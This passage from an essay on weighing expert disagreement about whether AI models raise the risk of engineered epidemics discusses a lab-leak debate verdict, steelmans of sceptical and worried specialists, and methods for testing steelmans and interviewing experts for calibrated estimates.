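His point about averages is mathematically sound. Suppose one side says that a piece of evidence favours a laboratory leak by two to one, and the other says it favours zoonosis by 100 to one. The geometric average favours zoonosis by about seven to one, so the side with the more extreme number has more influence. It is less clear whether this decided the debate. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had mocked some very extreme odds from Miller, but later explained in *Highlights From The Comments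 On The Lab Leak Debate* that Miller had not meant them seriously.

The verdict also does not prove that the virus had a natural origin. If each judge had an independent 80% chance of being right and neither could abstain, a unanimous verdict would be correct about 94% of the time. But these judges heard the same speakers and saw the same slides, so they could easily have made the same mistake. The verdict agrees with the average view of the scientists and superforecasters surveyed on the question, but they relied on much of the same public evidence as the judges.

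A debate like this would work badly on whether AI could help somebody cause an epidemic, because nobody has a settled answer about a future event. Speakers who wanted to win would also have a reason to describe specifically how an attack could succeed, which specialists should keep to themselves. Narrower questions about past events are more suitable, because judges can assess competing accounts of what happened. For example, two specialists could debate why novices failed in Active Site's laboratory trial, in front of judges who had read the participants' conversations with the models.

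### A steelman for each side

Worried readers often assume that sceptical laboratory scientists have not noticed how good the models are. A fairer statement of the sceptics' case might be:

> Experiments fail for reasons that trained people cannot identify, even with a supervisor, a proven protocol and a good laboratory. Models already score higher than most virologists on written questions, yet about 95% of the beginners who used them in a real laboratory did not finish the work, although they had free equipment and no need to hide. An attacker would have to do harder work in secret, with no safe way to learn whether the result worked. A cult with perhaps a billion dollars sprayed anthrax and harmed nobody. Models will improve and automation may eventually change this, but people have made the same prediction about every new technology for 20 years. Meanwhile, the restrictions fall on scientists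 who study disease. Anyone who wants more restrictions should first show that people can now do something in a laboratory that they could not do before.

Sceptics often assume that worried specialists think a chatbot can turn anyone into a weapons scientist. Few do, and their case might be:

> Most attempts would fail, and most people with the skill would never try, but a contagious disease keeps spreading after its release, so one success could kill millions. The difficulty of the work has protected everyone so far, but AI is making it easier and nobody knows how quickly. The trial on beginners used models from 2025 and was too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate. It also did not test small trained teams, who may need help with only one or two things. States have run secret weapons programmes after signing a treaty against them. The first clear proof that the danger is real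 could be an epidemic. Screening DNA orders and limiting a narrow set of questions is a small burden by comparison, and governments can relax the rules if the fear turns out to be wrong.

Both statements include the points that most attempts would fail and that models will improve. They differ on how much a rare success should count and who has to prove what. Each leaves out claims that many of its supporters would reject, such as Wilke's view that designing a virus with AI is virtually impossible, or the prediction that an attack is inevitable.

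### How to test a steelman

To test an outsider's statement of the sceptical case, an organiser could recruit 20 laboratory scientists who doubt the warnings, and ask three others who share that view to write their own statements of the same length. The 20 judges would read all four statements in random order, without names, and say which one the outsider wrote. They would also rate how far they agree with each statement and add anything important that was missing. Testing a statement of the worried case requires a separate panel of worried specialists.

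If the judges were only guessing, about five of the 20 would pick the steelman. Nine or more correct picks would be good evidence that the steelman had failed, since guessing would produce that result only about 4% of the time. A lower number would not prove success, because even if 40% of such scientists could spot the steelman, a panel of 20 would reach nine only about four times in ten. The agreement ratings are more useful because they show whether the judges accept the content, even if the style gives the writer away.

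The organiser could then let the judges question all four writers in text. The judges should ask questions that have no stock answer, such as which argument on their own side the writer considers weakest, or which colleague exaggerates. Someone who has only memorised the main points will probably struggle with these. The judges should not ask for anything that would be dangerous to publish.

### How an outsider can interview specialists

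A journalist or official cannot usually organise a panel, but can use most of the same ideas in a series of interviews.

1. **Choose people by the evidence they have handled.** Interview at least two people from each relevant profession, including somebody who has run a laboratory trial or tested a model. Ask everyone to name the most capable person who disagrees with them, and interview some of those people too. Keep a count of who declined.
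2. **Fix the question first.** Send a written definition of the event, the attacker, the period and the comparison. Agree on whether to use names, and explain that the interview does not need any method or agent.
3. **Ask for a number, then for what would change it.** A general question about why somebody holds a view tends to produce their most practised argument. It is better to ask what they would have to see by a certain date to double their estimate or halve it, and how likely they think that is.
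4. **Find out which reasons matter.** For each reason, ask whether their estimate would change if it turned out to be false. If not, it is not a crux, even if they have spent half an hour on it.
5. **State the argument back.** Continue until the interviewee accepts the summary without correction. Then read them the opposing case and ask which part of it they find hardest to answer.
6. **Let them check the write-up.** Send each interviewee the passages that describe their view and ask what is wrong or missing. They may correct facts and clarify their own position, but they should not rewrite the criticism of it or anybody else's answers. If somebody withdraws a claim, ask whether they no longer believe it or only regret saying it.
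7. **Report the disagreement in numbers.** "Seven of the 12, including both virologists" is more informative than "many experts". Give the best argument for the minority view, even if only one person holds it, and say what evidence that person has seen.

Asking for numbers also helps the interviewer notice contradictions. Suppose an interviewee puts a risk at 1%, thinks there is an even chance that a new model will pass some test, and says that the risk would then be 5%. The last two answers imply an overall risk of at least 2.5%, so the three answers cannot all be right. The interviewer should let the interviewee decide which one to change, because the correction often reveals what the person is surest of.

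The Forecasting Research Institute used a version of the check in step six. It sent its findings to participants, who suggested changes to the descriptions of their disagreements. An interviewer can also show the summary to someone who shares the view but did not take part, since interviewees may approve a text just because it contains their own words.

### What a steelman can get wrong

A steelman may be tidier than what anyone on that side believes. In the institute's project, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether people they respected would change their minds. A steelman of either position would probably leave this out, because "people I trust are worried" is a weak argument. But such trust may be an important part of why someone holds a view, and a reader who sees only the steelman will overestimate how much independent reasoning supports that view. A writer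 can prevent this by describing what people said and giving the steelman separately.

The writer of a steelman also decides which arguments count as strong. A security analyst who steelmans a virologist may choose the arguments that sound best to security analysts, such as the cost of an attack, and leave out the virologist's main reason, which might be years of watching good students fail. A steelman doesn't show how likely a position is to be true. Wilf's complaint suggests that writers should explain the other side's case as generously as possible but give their own honest probabilities.

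Some specialists also have reasons they cannot publish, so their published case will look weaker than it does to them. Whoever writes up the case can state that such a reason exists and how much the specialist's estimate would change without it. If the specialist says the estimate would fall from 2% to 0.5%, readers know how much of the 2% they are taking on trust. They still can't tell whether the hidden reason is a good one, so somebody with permission to see it and no stake in the answer would have to check.
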